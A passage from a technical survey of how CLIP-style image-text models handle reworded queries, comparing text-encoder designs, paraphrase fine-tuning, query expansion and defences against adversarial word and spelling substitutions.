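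NegCLIP recognises the original caption more often in every row. The small declines for paraphrases may only mean that it gets some additional cases right by narrow margins, which a change of wording can easily reverse. This can't explain the result for relations, where the share of triples in which both correct captions scored above the incorrect one fell from 56.3 to 52.3 per cent. NegCLIP may have learned to favour the wording of the original captions, but these figures aren't enough to confirm that.

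Other training methods give mixed results. Kargi and colleagues tested several fine-tuned versions of CLIP on both benchmarks. Their SugarCrepe averages include two kinds of change that are not in the triples, so the columns below are better for comparing models than for measuring exactly how much a paraphrase lowers the score.

| Model | SugarCrepe, pairs | SugarCrepe++, triples |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.8% | 59.7% |
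| CLoVe | 84.1% | 51.1% |
| CE-CLIP | 85.9% | 55.6% |
| DeGLA | 89.2% | 62.8% |
| CS-CLIP | 82.2% | 67.4% |
| ReadCLIP | 87.0% | 69.8% |
| CLIC, trained on RedCaps | 81.8% | 70.3% |

All six fine-tuned models beat CLIP on pairs, but CLoVe and CE-CLIP do worse than CLIP on triples. DeGLA scores highest on pairs but only slightly above CLIP on triples. CLIC has the highest score on triples, though its gain on pairs is much smaller than DeGLA's. A benchmark without paraphrases would therefore lead developers to choose the wrong model for a search engine that must handle varied wording.

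ReadCLIP does well on both, and its training includes aligning text descriptions with one another. This suggests that a model can be trained for stability and still be sensitive to meaning, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that part of the training. LaCLIP, which was trained on rewritten captions, passed only 46.0 per cent of the triples, but its dataset was far smaller than CLIP's, and the comparison includes no equivalent model trained without the rewriting. The next section covers more direct evidence from ParaCLIP, which was fine-tuned on paraphrases.

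Some methods for handling negation may also make results vary more between equivalent wordings. Xiao and colleagues' network treats "not any" as a weaker negation than "no" and gives it a smaller penalty, though "no dogs" and "not any dogs" exclude the same pictures. Xu's training pushes a caption away from its version with a true negation until their cosine similarity is below zero, even though both describe the same photo. The two texts can still score equally well on that photo, but the lower-ranked pictures they retrieve could be quite different.

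None of these studies measured the overlap between search results for two wordings. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with paraphrases and one without. Cheng and colleagues' paraphrase pairs would show whether training with paraphrases made the results more stable, and the triples would show whether the model trained that way could still recognise a wrong caption.

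## Which changes to the model or the query make results more stable?

Changing the text encoder has worked better than changing the query. Building the encoder on a frozen language model raised the average overlap between results for different wordings by about five points, and so did fine-tuning the encoder on paraphrases. Both methods lost little accuracy. Averaging several wordings of a query raised overlap by three points at most, and that was on a weaker model. Even the most stable model in these tests replaced about two of its top ten pictures when the wording changed.

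### Five text encoders

Cheng and colleagues trained five models that differ only in their text encoder. Each has an image encoder that starts from random weights, and each learns from the same 12 million image-text pairs with CLIP's contrastive loss. The text encoders are:

1. CLIP's own design, which also starts from random weights.
2. A language model that training can change in every layer (fine-tuned).
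3. The same language model with fixed weights (frozen), followed only by a small trainable network that maps its output into the joint embedding.
4. The frozen model with small trainable modules, called bottleneck adapters, inserted into each layer.
5. The frozen model followed by six new transformer layers, called alignment layers, which training can change.

The language model is DistilRoBERTa, a small network with 82 million parameters, compared with about 65 million in CLIP's text encoder. It had already been trained on a large collection of web pages and then on a billion sentences. All figures in the table are percentages.

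| Text encoder | Average overlap, small gallery | Average overlap, large gallery | ImageNet accuracy | Recall at 5 on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's design | 50.9 | 33.8 | 29.0 | 35.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 51.9 | 34.0 | 28.5 | 34.9 |
| Frozen | 65.6 | 52.0 | 18.7 | 25.8 |
| Frozen, with adapters | 65.5 | 52.7 | 18.8 | 25.5 |
| Frozen, with alignment layers | 68.3 | 55.2 | 29.0 | 35.8 |

The fine-tuned and frozen encoders start from identical weights, but after training the fine-tuned one is hardly more stable than CLIP's design. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned before. A test of sentence similarity supports this explanation. The frozen model's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with human ratings, compared with 0.72 for both the fine-tuned model and CLIP's design.

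Freezing the language model made results much more stable but much less accurate. ImageNet accuracy fell by about a third, and recall fell by ten points. A search engine built this way would return similar pictures for two wordings of the same query, but the right picture would more often be missing from both sets of results.

One reason freezing the language model lowers recall may be that the text vectors can then hardly change, so the image encoder has to do nearly all the adapting. When the image encoder started from a network already trained on ImageNet, freezing the language model lowered recall less, from 42.0 to 38.6 per cent.

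The alignment layers restored the lost accuracy and made results slightly more stable than freezing alone. Recall rose from 25.8 per cent without them to 33.1 with two layers, 35.8 with six and 36.4 with eight. Two layers were enough for the full gain in stability. The layers learn from the same noisy captions that harmed the fine-tuned model, but they didn't undo the benefit of freezing. If the frozen model gives two wordings nearly the same output, the layers after it have little information for separating them.

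The pattern was the same with a different type of image encoder, ResNet-50. Average overlap in the small gallery was 51.7 per cent for CLIP's design, 53.0 for the fine-tuned model, 68.6 for the frozen one and 69.0 with alignment layers. A lucky training run is therefore unlikely to have produced the result.

### The gain shrinks with more data

Cheng and colleagues then trained the version with alignment layers on LAION-400M, the dataset used to train OpenCLIP. OpenCLIP is the best comparison because the two models differ mainly in their text encoders.

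| Model | Average overlap, small gallery | Average overlap, large gallery | ImageNet accuracy | Recall at 5 on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 68.1 | 51.5 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Frozen, with alignment layers | 73.7 | 60.2 | 60.5 | 60.0 |

When the training data grew from 12 million to 400 million pairs, the new text encoder's gain in overlap fell from 17.4 to 5.6 points in the small gallery and from 21.4 to 8.7 in the large one, because CLIP's design also becomes more stable with more data. Models trained on billions of pairs might therefore benefit even less. With 400 million pairs, the new encoder raised the number of top-ten pictures shared by the two wordings from about 7.5 to 8.0 in the small gallery and from about 6.0 to 6.7 in the large one.

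The change lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 2.4 points and recall by about one point. Average accuracy on a wider set of 35 tagging tests rose from 45.8 to 46.6 per cent, but it would have fallen slightly without one dataset of eye photographs, where accuracy rose from 25.2 to 63.2 per cent. Among the everyday categories, accuracy fell most on flower names, from 68.0 to 56.5 per cent.

The new encoder also handled most of the caption changes in COCO-TP better than OpenCLIP did. Its combined recall fell by 9.8 per cent on average, compared with 13.7 for OpenCLIP. Synonyms reduced recall by 10.0 per cent rather than 13.2, and keyboard errors reduced it by 25.4 per cent rather than 34.6. Translation into German and back was an exception, with small losses of 3.5 per cent for the new encoder and 2.7 for OpenCLIP.

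### Fine-tuning on paraphrases

Cheng and colleagues' method requires training a new image encoder. In *Fine-tuning CLIP Text Encoders with Two-step Paraphrasing*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2024) kept the existing image encoder and fine-tuned only the text encoder. They call the resulting model ParaCLIP.

First, they generated paraphrases in two steps. Web captions often contain product codes, file extensions and stray punctuation, so a language model rewrote each caption concisely in plain language. It then rewrote that version in different words. For example, a "reversible" cake plate became one that "can be flipped over". ChatGPT wrote both versions for 300,000 captions for about $130, and the researchers used these to train an open language model that wrote the rest. The final dataset had 5 million pictures from LAION-400M, each with a caption and two paraphrases.

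To describe the training objective, let u be a picture's vector, c the vector of its original caption, p that of the first paraphrase and r that of the second. Let C(a, b) be the contrastive loss in which each a and its own b form the true pair. The objective is

L = C(u, r) + C(c, p) + C(p, r).

The first term is CLIP's usual loss, with the second paraphrase in place of the caption. The other two terms compare texts directly. The second connects untidy captions with plain language, and the third brings two plain wordings together.

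Kim and colleagues applied the method to five small CLIP-type models. The table shows percentages before and after, with average overlap measured in the small gallery.

| Starting model | Average overlap | ImageNet accuracy | Recall at 5 on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 67.2 → 72.2 | 63.4 → 63.5 | 54.8 → 58.8 |
| OpenCLIP, 400 million pairs | 67.6 → 71.3 | 60.2 → 60.8 | 59.4 → 59.4 |
| OpenCLIP, 2 billion pairs | 70.6 → 73.2 | 66.5 → 65.5 | 64.8 → 63.3 |
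| OpenCLIP with RoBERTa, 2 billion pairs | 72.5 → 74.5 | 61.8 → 61.4 | 62.6 → 62.0 |
| LaCLIP, 400 million pairs | 69.9 → 73.5 | 64.5 → 64.5 | 55.5 → 58.0 |

Overlap rose for every model, but generally by less where it was already high. The original CLIP gained 5 points without losing accuracy. The two models trained on 2 billion pairs gained 2 to 3 points and lost a little accuracy. Kim and colleagues think a larger batch size might prevent the loss, since raising theirs from 256 to about 3,000 had helped.

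The gain in CLIP's Jaccard score, from 57.7 to 63.3 per cent, is small in practice: about 7.8 shared pictures out of ten instead of 7.3. The best score in the table, 74.5, corresponds to about 8.0.

All these scores come from single runs. Cheng and colleagues tested the same public versions of both models on the same benchmark and got 67.0 per cent for CLIP and 68.1 per cent for OpenCLIP, compared with 67.2 and 67.6 here. Differences of up to half a point therefore mean little.

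ParaCLIP's training also resembles the test, since the instruction in its second step is much like the one GPT-3 received for the benchmark, so the gain could be smaller for everyday rewordings.

The models became more stable without ignoring differences in meaning, at least on two tests from ARO, the benchmark of swapped words described in the previous section. On the test where the wrong caption swaps who did what, CLIP's accuracy rose from 59.7 to 60.7 per cent and OpenCLIP's from 46.4 to 55.4. On the test where the wrong caption swaps properties, CLIP's accuracy rose from 63.2 to 64.3. These scores are still low, since guessing would give 50 per cent.

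### Which of the three losses matters?

Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP with other combinations of losses on the same pictures. The table uses the symbols defined above.

| Losses | Average overlap | ImageNet accuracy | Recall at 5 on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.2% | 63.4% | 54.8% |
| C(u, c) | 68.9% | 63.7% | 58.0% |
| C(u, c) + C(u, p) + C(u, r) | 71.3% | 64.1% | 58.8% |
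| C(c, p) + C(p, r) | 70.5% | 56.7% | 51.8% |
| C(u, c) + C(c, p) + C(p, r) | 69.6% | 63.1% | 58.1% |
| C(u, r) + C(c, p) + C(p, r), ParaCLIP | 72.2% | 63.5% | 58.8% |

Without a loss that involves pictures, ImageNet accuracy fell by almost 7 points. This is because, as with the topological losses in multilingual training, comparing texts only with each other doesn't determine where they lie relative to the pictures. If training rotated all the text vectors together, the two text losses would stay the same, but the search results could change completely.

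Most of ParaCLIP's gain in overlap came without the losses that compare texts. Training on ordinary captions alone raised overlap by 1.7 points. Adding both paraphrases as further captions for the same pictures, still without those losses, brought the total gain to 4.1 points. The full objective added only 0.9 points, not much more than the differences between the two groups' measurements.

One possible reason CLIP is unstable is that its loss never compares two texts. Adding such a comparison helps, but linking texts indirectly, by training on several wordings for each picture, seems to work almost as well. ParaCLIP's text losses had a clearer effect on sentence similarity, where the average correlation with human ratings was 0.72, compared with 0.69 when the paraphrases served only as captions.

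### Rewriting captions before training

The original training of LaCLIP, one of the starting models above, already included varied wordings of each caption. In *Improving CLIP Training with Language Rewrites*, Fan, Krishnan and colleagues (2023) noted that CLIP's training alters a picture slightly each time it appears but repeats its caption word for word. They used the language model LLaMA to write four new versions of each caption. Each time a picture appears in training, the program picks one of its five captions at random.

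LLaMA was not trained to follow instructions, so each request included three example captions with their rewrites. The examples came from ChatGPT, Google's Bard, people, and COCO, a dataset in which every photo has five captions by different writers.

Fan and colleagues mainly wanted a better tagger, and their method raised ImageNet accuracy from 62.0 to 64.4 per cent with LAION-400M and from 40.2 to 48.4 per cent with 12 million pairs. The effect on stability was smaller. In Kim and colleagues' tests, LaCLIP's average overlap was 69.9 per cent, 2.3 points above OpenCLIP's, but its recall at 5 on COCO was 55.5 per cent, 3.9 points below OpenCLIP's.

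The rewrites may explain part of the lower recall. When Fan and colleagues asked ChatGPT for examples, they told it to rewrite captions "vividly", and LLaMA copied the style. It changed a caption about a man driving a car through the mountains to say he was "confidently navigating a winding mountain road with breathtaking views". The photo may not show a winding road or a good view, so a model trained on such texts learns to accept details that nobody has checked against the image. ParaCLIP's prompts called for concise paraphrases with the same meaning, and fine-tuning LaCLIP on those paraphrases raised both overlap and recall.

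LaCLIP also requires a lot of computing. Generating one set of rewrites for 3 million captions took seven hours on eight graphics processors. At that rate, four sets for 400 million captions would take about 30,000 processor-hours, over four times as many as Cheng and colleagues used for their entire training run, which took one week on 40 processors. Newer software would probably be faster.

### Larger language models as text encoders

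In *LLM2CLIP*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) replaced CLIP's text encoder with Meta's Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters that is far larger than DistilRoBERTa. Using Llama without preparing it first lowered average recall for image search across several datasets from 72.0 to 62.5 per cent.

Training a language model to predict the next word does not require it to give different captions clearly different vectors. Huang and colleagues therefore first trained Llama on captions alone, with a contrastive loss that treated two captions of the same picture as a true pair. They then froze Llama, added four small trainable layers, and trained these layers together with CLIP's image encoder. This raised average recall to 81.0 per cent. Fine-tuning the original pair of encoders instead gave 72.3 per cent, so the improvement came from the language model rather than from the extra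 training.

The first stage of training depends on pairing two different captions of the same photo. In a test with a smaller Llama model, average recall was 77.9 per cent with such pairs and 57.7 per cent when the same caption was passed through the network twice, with random changes inside the network. However, two captions of one photo are often not paraphrases, since one may mention a dog that the other leaves out, so this training could make the model represent some texts with different meanings too similarly.

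The design resembles the alignment layers and has a similar drawback. A large CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.5 to 74.3 per cent, while its recall at 1 on COCO rose from 36.5 to 56.4. Huang and colleagues suggest that search benefits because it uses a broad, common vocabulary, whereas ImageNet requires fine distinctions between obscure names.

These figures measure accuracy, not stability. The Llama-based model that was least affected by synonyms and paraphrases in Tran and Rossetto's tests is of this type, but even its result lists overlapped little between wordings. Two other models were also significantly more stable than average across all kinds of change. One has a multilingual text encoder, and the other, described in *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), was trained to resist spelling changes.

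The embedders released in 2026, such as Qwen3-VL-Embedding, also start from language models, but their developers train those models further instead of freezing them. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, further training removed nearly all of the benefit. It may not do so in the newer embedders, because they are trained on much more varied data, including pairs of texts.

### When the paraphrases are wrong

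Kwon, Min and Sohn (2025), in *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions*, tested the effect of adding a paraphrase loss to training with wrong captions. Their model, READ-CLIP, is the ReadCLIP that did well in the previous section on triples of two correct captions and one wrong one.

READ-CLIP combines three losses. One is CLIP's loss with specially made wrong captions. Another, the alignment loss, brings a caption and its paraphrase together in the same way as ParaCLIP's text losses. The third is a reconstruction loss. It passes the caption's vector v to a frozen language model, which has to reproduce a different caption y of the same picture. If W is a trainable matrix that converts the vector into the right form, this loss is the average of

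−log p(y | Wv),

so it is small when the vector contains enough information to make the other caption likely. Asking for the original caption instead made the vectors of two correct captions drift apart, apparently because the encoder learned to store exact wording.

The table shows the share of triples that each version passed, first with the photo and then with the texts alone. All versions were trained on the same 100,000 COCO examples.

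| Losses added to training with wrong captions | With photo | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 66.0% |
| Reconstruction | 69.7% | 64.8% |
| Alignment of paraphrases | 70.2% | 67.0% |
| Both | 69.8% | 66.2% |
| Both, with 10% of paraphrases wrong | 67.1% | 64.7% |
| Both, with 20% of paraphrases wrong | 65.1% | 62.9% |

The alignment loss alone adds about one point, and most of READ-CLIP's lead over the original CLIP comes from other parts of the training. The original CLIP passed 60.0 per cent with the photo. In a separate comparison, ordinary fine-tuning on COCO, with no wrong captions or added losses, reached 66.2 per cent.

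For the last two rows, Kwon and colleagues replaced some paraphrases with unrelated captions. They conclude that the method is reasonably robust, because the average over five benchmarks fell only from 64.1 to 62.9 per cent when 10 per cent of the paraphrases were wrong. But leaving out the alignment loss gave 63.9 per cent, which is better than training with one wrong paraphrase in ten. This is a harsh test, because an unrelated caption is a worse error than the slight shifts in meaning that a language model usually introduces. Still, the quality of paraphrases seems to matter more than their number, since using five per caption instead of one raised the share of triples passed with the photo by only one percentage point, from 69.8 to 70.8 per cent.

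### Averaging several wordings of a query

A service that can't retrain its model can still change the query. Search engines for text have long had the same difficulty with synonyms, and query expansion is one of the standard remedies. In Cheng and colleagues' version, the program generates K alternative wordings q₁ to q_K of a query q, encodes all of them with the text encoder T, and searches with the average:

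z = (T(q) + T(q₁) + … + T(q_K)) / (K + 1)

The tests used K = 3 and the model with CLIP's design trained on 12 million pairs. They compared two sources of alternative queries. The program used WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by meaning, to replace one word of the query with a synonym. Parrot, a language model, paraphrased the whole sentence.

| Method | Average overlap, small gallery | Recall at 5 on COCO |
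|---|---|---|
| Original query | 50.9% | 35.8% |
| Average with WordNet synonyms | 52.4% | 34.8% |
| Average with Parrot paraphrases | 53.9% | 36.7% |
| Alignment layers, original query | 68.3% | 35.8% |

Parrot's paraphrases improved both measures slightly. WordNet's synonyms made results a little more stable but less accurate. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the program often chose a synonym for the wrong meaning of a word. With K = 3, one wrong synonym has a quarter of the weight. If it gives the right picture a score 0.08 lower than the original query does, the average drops by 0.02, which is enough for the right picture to lose many close comparisons.

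The gains are probably small because averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the texts share, and a query and its expansions have most of their words in common. Averaging over templates can't correct a badly chosen category name for the same reason. If the shared error and each text's own error have equal variance, three expansions bring two wordings only about 21 per cent closer together, and even an unlimited number would bring them only 29 per cent closer.

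Expansion works much better if both wordings lead to the same set of texts. If a thesaurus expands both "kid" and "child" to "kid", "child" and "youngster", the two averages are identical, and so are the results. This is realistic for a single common word but rare for full sentences, where several words differ and the program replaces only one at a time.

Averaging the vectors of several wordings would make a filter let through too many matches if its threshold was chosen for single wordings. The average of different unit-length vectors is shorter than one, and cosine similarity divides by that length, which raises the score. For four wordings with a similarity of 0.9 to each other, an average score of 0.25 becomes 0.26. The order of the pictures stays the same.

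### Rewriting the query in a standard form

Another approach is to convert different wordings into one standard text before encoding it. Most of the models Tran and Rossetto tested put all text in lower case, so capital letters had no effect on those models' rankings. A service could likewise remove the effect of a final full stop by deleting it.

A language model could do the same for synonyms and sentence structure by turning "a youngster clutching a pizza box" and "a kid holding a box of pizza" into the same plain sentence, much like the first step of ParaCLIP's paraphrasing. The potential gain is large because identical texts give identical results. The average overlap is 67.2 per cent, so a rewriter would need to produce the same text for only about 15 per cent of query pairs to match ParaCLIP's gain, provided that it didn't reduce the overlap for the other pairs.

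This condition may be hard to meet. A rewriter that changes "matha" to "math", as in the dialect tests, gives stable results for the wrong query. It might also lose a detail that the user cares about, such as by changing "grinning" to "smiling".

Shortening a query to keywords is a poor substitute for rewriting it. In Tran and Rossetto's tests, keeping only a query's keywords or nouns changed the results considerably, more than shuffling its words did.

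### Adding a keyword search

Many photo collections also have captions, tags or file names. A search engine can look for the query's words in these texts and combine the result with the vector score:

s = λ × vector score + (1 − λ) × keyword score,

where λ sets the balance between the two. Cheng and colleagues did not test this combination, but the way keyword search works suggests that it would have mixed effects on stability.

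Adding a keyword score to the vector score should help when a rewording keeps the important words, as in a change from active to passive, because the keyword score then stays nearly the same. It should also help with product codes and rare names that the text encoder represents poorly. But it could make results less stable when the rewording uses a synonym. Suppose one photo is captioned "kid eating pizza" and another "child eating pizza", and their vector scores differ by only 0.01 for either query. If a matching word adds 0.05, the photo whose caption has the query's word leads by about 0.06. With thousands of such photos, "kid" and "child" could return two almost separate sets of pictures.

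Adding synonyms to the keyword search would remove this problem because both photos would then get the extra 0.05. But the search engine would need to identify which meaning of a word applies, as with WordNet.

### Cost, delay and re-indexing

A service that replaces its image encoder has to recompute the vectors for its whole gallery, and it can't mix old and new vectors in one search. For a large photo library, this may matter more than the cost of training. The table compares the methods on this point. The gains in overlap come from different starting models, so they are only roughly comparable.

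| Method | Gain in average overlap, small gallery | Preparation | Extra work per query | New image vectors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen language model with alignment layers | 5.6 points | 40 processors for a week | little | yes |
| LaCLIP | 2.3 points | full training, plus rewriting all captions | none | yes |
| LLM2CLIP | no comparable figure | training on millions of pairs | a model with 8 billion parameters | yes |
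| ParaCLIP | 2.0 to 5.0 points | one pass over 5 million examples on eight processors | none | no |
| Average with WordNet synonyms | 1.5 points | none | three more texts to encode | no |
| Average with Parrot paraphrases | 3.0 points | none | three paraphrases to write and encode | no |

ParaCLIP is the way to get a substantial gain from an existing CLIP model with the least computation. It trains only the text encoder, and searches take as long as before. The DialectGen method for teaching an encoder new dialect words has the same advantages, so a developer could combine the two.

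Writing paraphrases or a standard version of each query takes longer than encoding it, and could add about as much delay as translating the query first. A service could store rewrites of common queries, but rare queries would still be slow.

The delay matters much less for tagging, because a service encodes each category name only once and so can use paraphrases or an 8-billion-parameter text encoder. It would still have to reset its thresholds after any change to the text encoder, because every picture's score can shift even when its vector stays the same.

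## How much worse is rewording chosen to mislead the model?

Wording chosen to mislead a model can cause far more errors than ordinary rewording, even when both draw on the same lists of synonyms. In one test on film reviews, most random word substitutions did not mislead a text classifier, but substitutions chosen to mislead it succeeded on about nine reviews in ten. The clearest evidence for image search comes from small spelling changes. Changing two characters in each query, chosen to mislead the model, lowered a large CLIP model's recall at 1 on COCO from 49 to 31 per cent.

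### Average case and worst case

A model's average-case error on a text is its expected error over ordinary rewordings. Its worst-case error is its largest error over a set of allowed rewordings. If ℓ(x′) is 1 when the model gets the wording x′ wrong and 0 when it gets it right, then

average-case error = Σ p(x′) ℓ(x′)

worst-case error = max ℓ(x′), over all x′ in S,

where p(x′) is the probability that someone uses the wording x′, and S is the allowed set. If a text has 100 equally likely wordings and the model gets two of them wrong, its average-case error is 2 per cent and its worst-case error is 100 per cent. A model is robust in either sense when the corresponding error is low.

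Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, tested how well BERT, a language model, classified film reviews after deliberately misleading and random rewording. By changing an average of 4.5 words per review, they misled the model in more than 89.7 per cent of cases. Yet in over 90 per cent of the sets of reworded reviews, a random rewording had more than a 90 per cent chance of leaving the answer correct. Misleading wordings therefore existed for most reviews but were usually a small share of the set.

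Random sampling therefore works well for estimating the average but poorly for finding the worst case. Yang and colleagues use a standard bound on sampling error, under which an estimate is within ε of the true share with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of samples exceeds ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95 per cent confidence, 738 samples are enough. But if one wording in 10,000 fails, 738 random samples have only a 7 per cent chance of including a failure.

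An average can also hide consistent effects. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of the language model Llama-3-8B on a test of social bias by only 0.12 per cent overall. Synonyms alone lowered it by 1.6 per cent, while a more formal style raised it by 1.92 per cent.

A deliberate search for failures can miss some, so accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. The 2026 survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* describes four defences that protect text and multimodal models using diffusion, a method of gradually removing noise. Nobody had yet tested any of them with an attack that fully takes the defence into account.

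### Which rewordings should the set allow?

The worst case is informative only if every allowed wording keeps the meaning. A few wordings that change it hardly affect an average, but a search for the largest error tends to find them. Suppose each text has 100 allowed wordings, and 1 per cent of all the wordings, distributed at random, change the meaning. Then 63 per cent of the texts have at least one such wording, and a model that responds correctly to the new meaning could be counted as wrong on all of those texts.

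No one can check every wording of a long text by hand. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used film reviews with a median of 10³¹ allowed versions each. They allowed up to eight replacements per word, taken from a vector space that keeps words with opposite meanings apart, and used a language model to reject replacements that made the text much less likely. In earlier work with similar replacement lists, people had judged that the altered texts kept their labels.

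However, a rewording can change a text's meaning without changing its label. Replacing "cat" with "kitten" leaves a film review just as positive, but it changes which photos fit a caption. *Robustness in Both Domains* cites a study in which 56.5 per cent of word-level changes altered the meaning of the sentence, and therefore uses changes to single characters.

Spelling changes need checking too, since changing one letter can turn "boat" into "goat". In their search and image generation tests, the researchers rejected edits that produced new English words. The check relied on a dictionary, so some abbreviations and uncommon words still got through.

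Scoring can also make a model look more sensitive to rewording than it is. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven language models with 12 prompt templates and found that much of the variation came from scoring methods that rejected correct answers when they were worded unexpectedly. But *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that most models lost accuracy when the questions were paraphrased. Comparing two lists of pictures avoids the scoring problem, but testing a tagger against one accepted name per category does not.

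### What if someone tries five times?

Suppose someone tries five wordings of a request, and a filter catches each with probability 0.8. If the attempts are independent, the filter catches all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the probability that at least one passes is about 0.67.

Real attempts are rarely independent, because the wordings share a meaning and go through the same encoder. If the filter catches either every wording of a request or none, five attempts are no better than one. As an intermediate case, it might catch every wording of half the requests, and each wording of the other half with probability 0.6. All three filters catch 80 per cent of single attempts, but the chance that at least one attempt passes differs:

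| Attempts | Independent | Half the requests always caught | All wordings treated alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% | 20% |

Dependence between wordings can also raise the chance of getting through above 67 per cent. If five wordings each passed the filter on a different 20 per cent of requests, every request would get through with one of them. The filter may also catch fewer than 80 per cent of later attempts if the person can see which earlier ones failed and choose the next wording accordingly.

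*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) gives a real example of dependent attempts, using ordinary paraphrases. Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 29.18 with one wording per task. When only the lowest score on each task counted, the average fell to 21.01 with two wordings, 13.95 with five and 9.38 with eleven. The second wording lowered the average by about 8 points, but the eleventh lowered it by only half a point.

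If each answer had scored either 0 or 100 and the results had been independent, the lowest of five would have averaged about 0.2. The actual average fell much more slowly, which suggests that the model does some tasks well in almost any wording, although partial scores could explain part of the difference.

### Training the text encoder to resist spelling changes

*Robustness in Both Domains* introduced LEAF, short for Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning, which trains CLIP's text encoder to ignore small spelling changes. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. With T₀ as a frozen copy of the original encoder and T as the new one, the loss for N captions is, apart from a constant factor,

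L = (1/N) Σᵢ max ‖T₀(xᵢ) − T(x′)‖², over allowed texts x′ within one character of xᵢ.

This method trains the new encoder to give even the most damaging misspelling of a caption the vector that the correct caption originally had. The loss resembles the one M-CLIP uses to copy English vectors for translations, except that it counts only the worst version of each caption. Finding the most damaging misspelling would be slow, so the program tries a limited number of edits and trains on the worst one. The training uses 80,000 captions and no pictures.

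Earlier defences for CLIP mostly trained the image encoder to resist tiny changes to pixels. That can't make text vectors more stable, because text doesn't pass through the image encoder. The table shows a large CLIP model's percentage accuracy with each combination of encoders. In the news test, the model assigns each article to one of four topics by comparing its text with a picture for each topic.

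| Encoders with robust training | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, altered pixels | News, original | News, one character altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4 | 0.0 | 74.4 | 44.7 |
| Image only | 74.7 | 47.6 | 78.7 | 44.5 |
| Text only | 73.4 | 0.0 | 73.9 | 60.1 |
| Both | 72.6 | 46.0 | 78.0 | 63.2 |

Training the text encoder on random edits gave about half the benefit of the full method, which searches for damaging edits. Starting from the model with the robust image encoder, random edits raised accuracy on altered news by 9.9 points, compared with 18.7 points for the full method.

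Even with both robust encoders, the model's accuracy on short film-review sentences fell from 71.9 to 23.2 per cent when one character was altered. The classification tests did not check whether alterations created new words, so some of the altered texts may have changed their meaning.

### A stand-in for a content filter

Developers use CLIP to filter training data and detect sexual images, where missing an item can do harm. LEAF used search on COCO as a stand-in for such a filter. For 1,000 queries, a program looked for changes of one or two characters that moved the text vector towards an unrelated sentence. The table shows recall at 1, in per cent, averaged over three of these unrelated sentences. The robust versions have new text and image encoders.

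| Model | Original query | One character altered | Two characters altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, large | 49.1 | 37.3 | 30.7 |
| CLIP, large, robust | 48.7 | 45.1 | 40.2 |
| OpenCLIP, H size | 58.6 | 47.8 | 39.3 |
| OpenCLIP, H size, robust | 56.8 | 53.0 | 49.3 |
| OpenCLIP, g size | 60.6 | 47.9 | 37.5 |
| OpenCLIP, g size, robust | 56.0 | 52.3 | 48.7 |

Altering two characters lowered the ordinary models' scores by 18 to 23 points and the robust models' scores by 7 to 8. The largest ordinary model lost the most, so there is no sign that size alone protects a model. As in the news test, training on random edits helped. With two characters altered, it raised the large CLIP model's average to 36.3 per cent, an increase of nearly three-fifths of the full gain.

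COCO is only a rough stand-in because recall at 1 involves no threshold. The program also targeted three particular sentences, and a search designed to lower the correct picture's rank might reduce recall further. These figures can't be compared directly with the losses from ordinary typos in COCO-TP, because the models, measures and numbers of altered characters differ.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

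Stronger training can worsen the model's performance on unaltered inputs. The table starts with the large model with a robust image encoder and an ordinary text encoder, then shows the effect of different kinds of text training. All figures are percentages.

| Edits used in training | ImageNet, original | News, one character altered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 44.5 |
| One character, no new English words | 72.6 | 63.2 |
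| One character, any | 65.5 | 66.3 |
| Two characters, no new English words | 70.5 | 63.5 |
| Two characters, any | 53.3 | 67.8 |

Checking that edits preserve meaning matters in training as well as in testing. When training allowed any one-character edit, instead of only those that create no new English words, the encoder gained 3 points on altered news but lost 7 on ImageNet. Without the restriction, the encoder can be trained to treat "boat" and "goat" as the same text. The researchers found that the vectors of ImageNet category names moved closer together, which makes the categories harder to distinguish.

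With the restriction, recall at 1 in ordinary search fell by only 0.4 points for the large CLIP model. It fell by 4.7 points for the biggest OpenCLIP model, but part of that drop may come from the model's new image encoder.

### Does resistance to misspellings help with synonyms?

LEAF's researchers did not study changes to whole words, and their loss gives little reason to expect an improvement. "Kid" and "child" are both spelt correctly, so the training tries to preserve each one's original vector. If the new encoder's vectors for two texts a and b are each within distance ε of the originals, then

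‖T(a) − T(b)‖ ≥ ‖T₀(a) − T₀(b)‖ − 2ε.

An encoder that met the objective perfectly would have ε = 0 and would keep all of CLIP's sensitivity to synonyms.

The spelling-resistant model in Tran and Rossetto's video-search test was one of the LEAF models. Its overlap was among the highest after surface changes such as typing errors and punctuation, but it remained sensitive to paraphrases. The test used ordinary rewordings, so worst-case overlap is probably lower.

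Developers could use LEAF's approach with a list of checked paraphrases in place of nearby spellings. The dialect training described earlier is similar, but it averages over its pairs instead of looking for the worst one.

### Training against word substitutions

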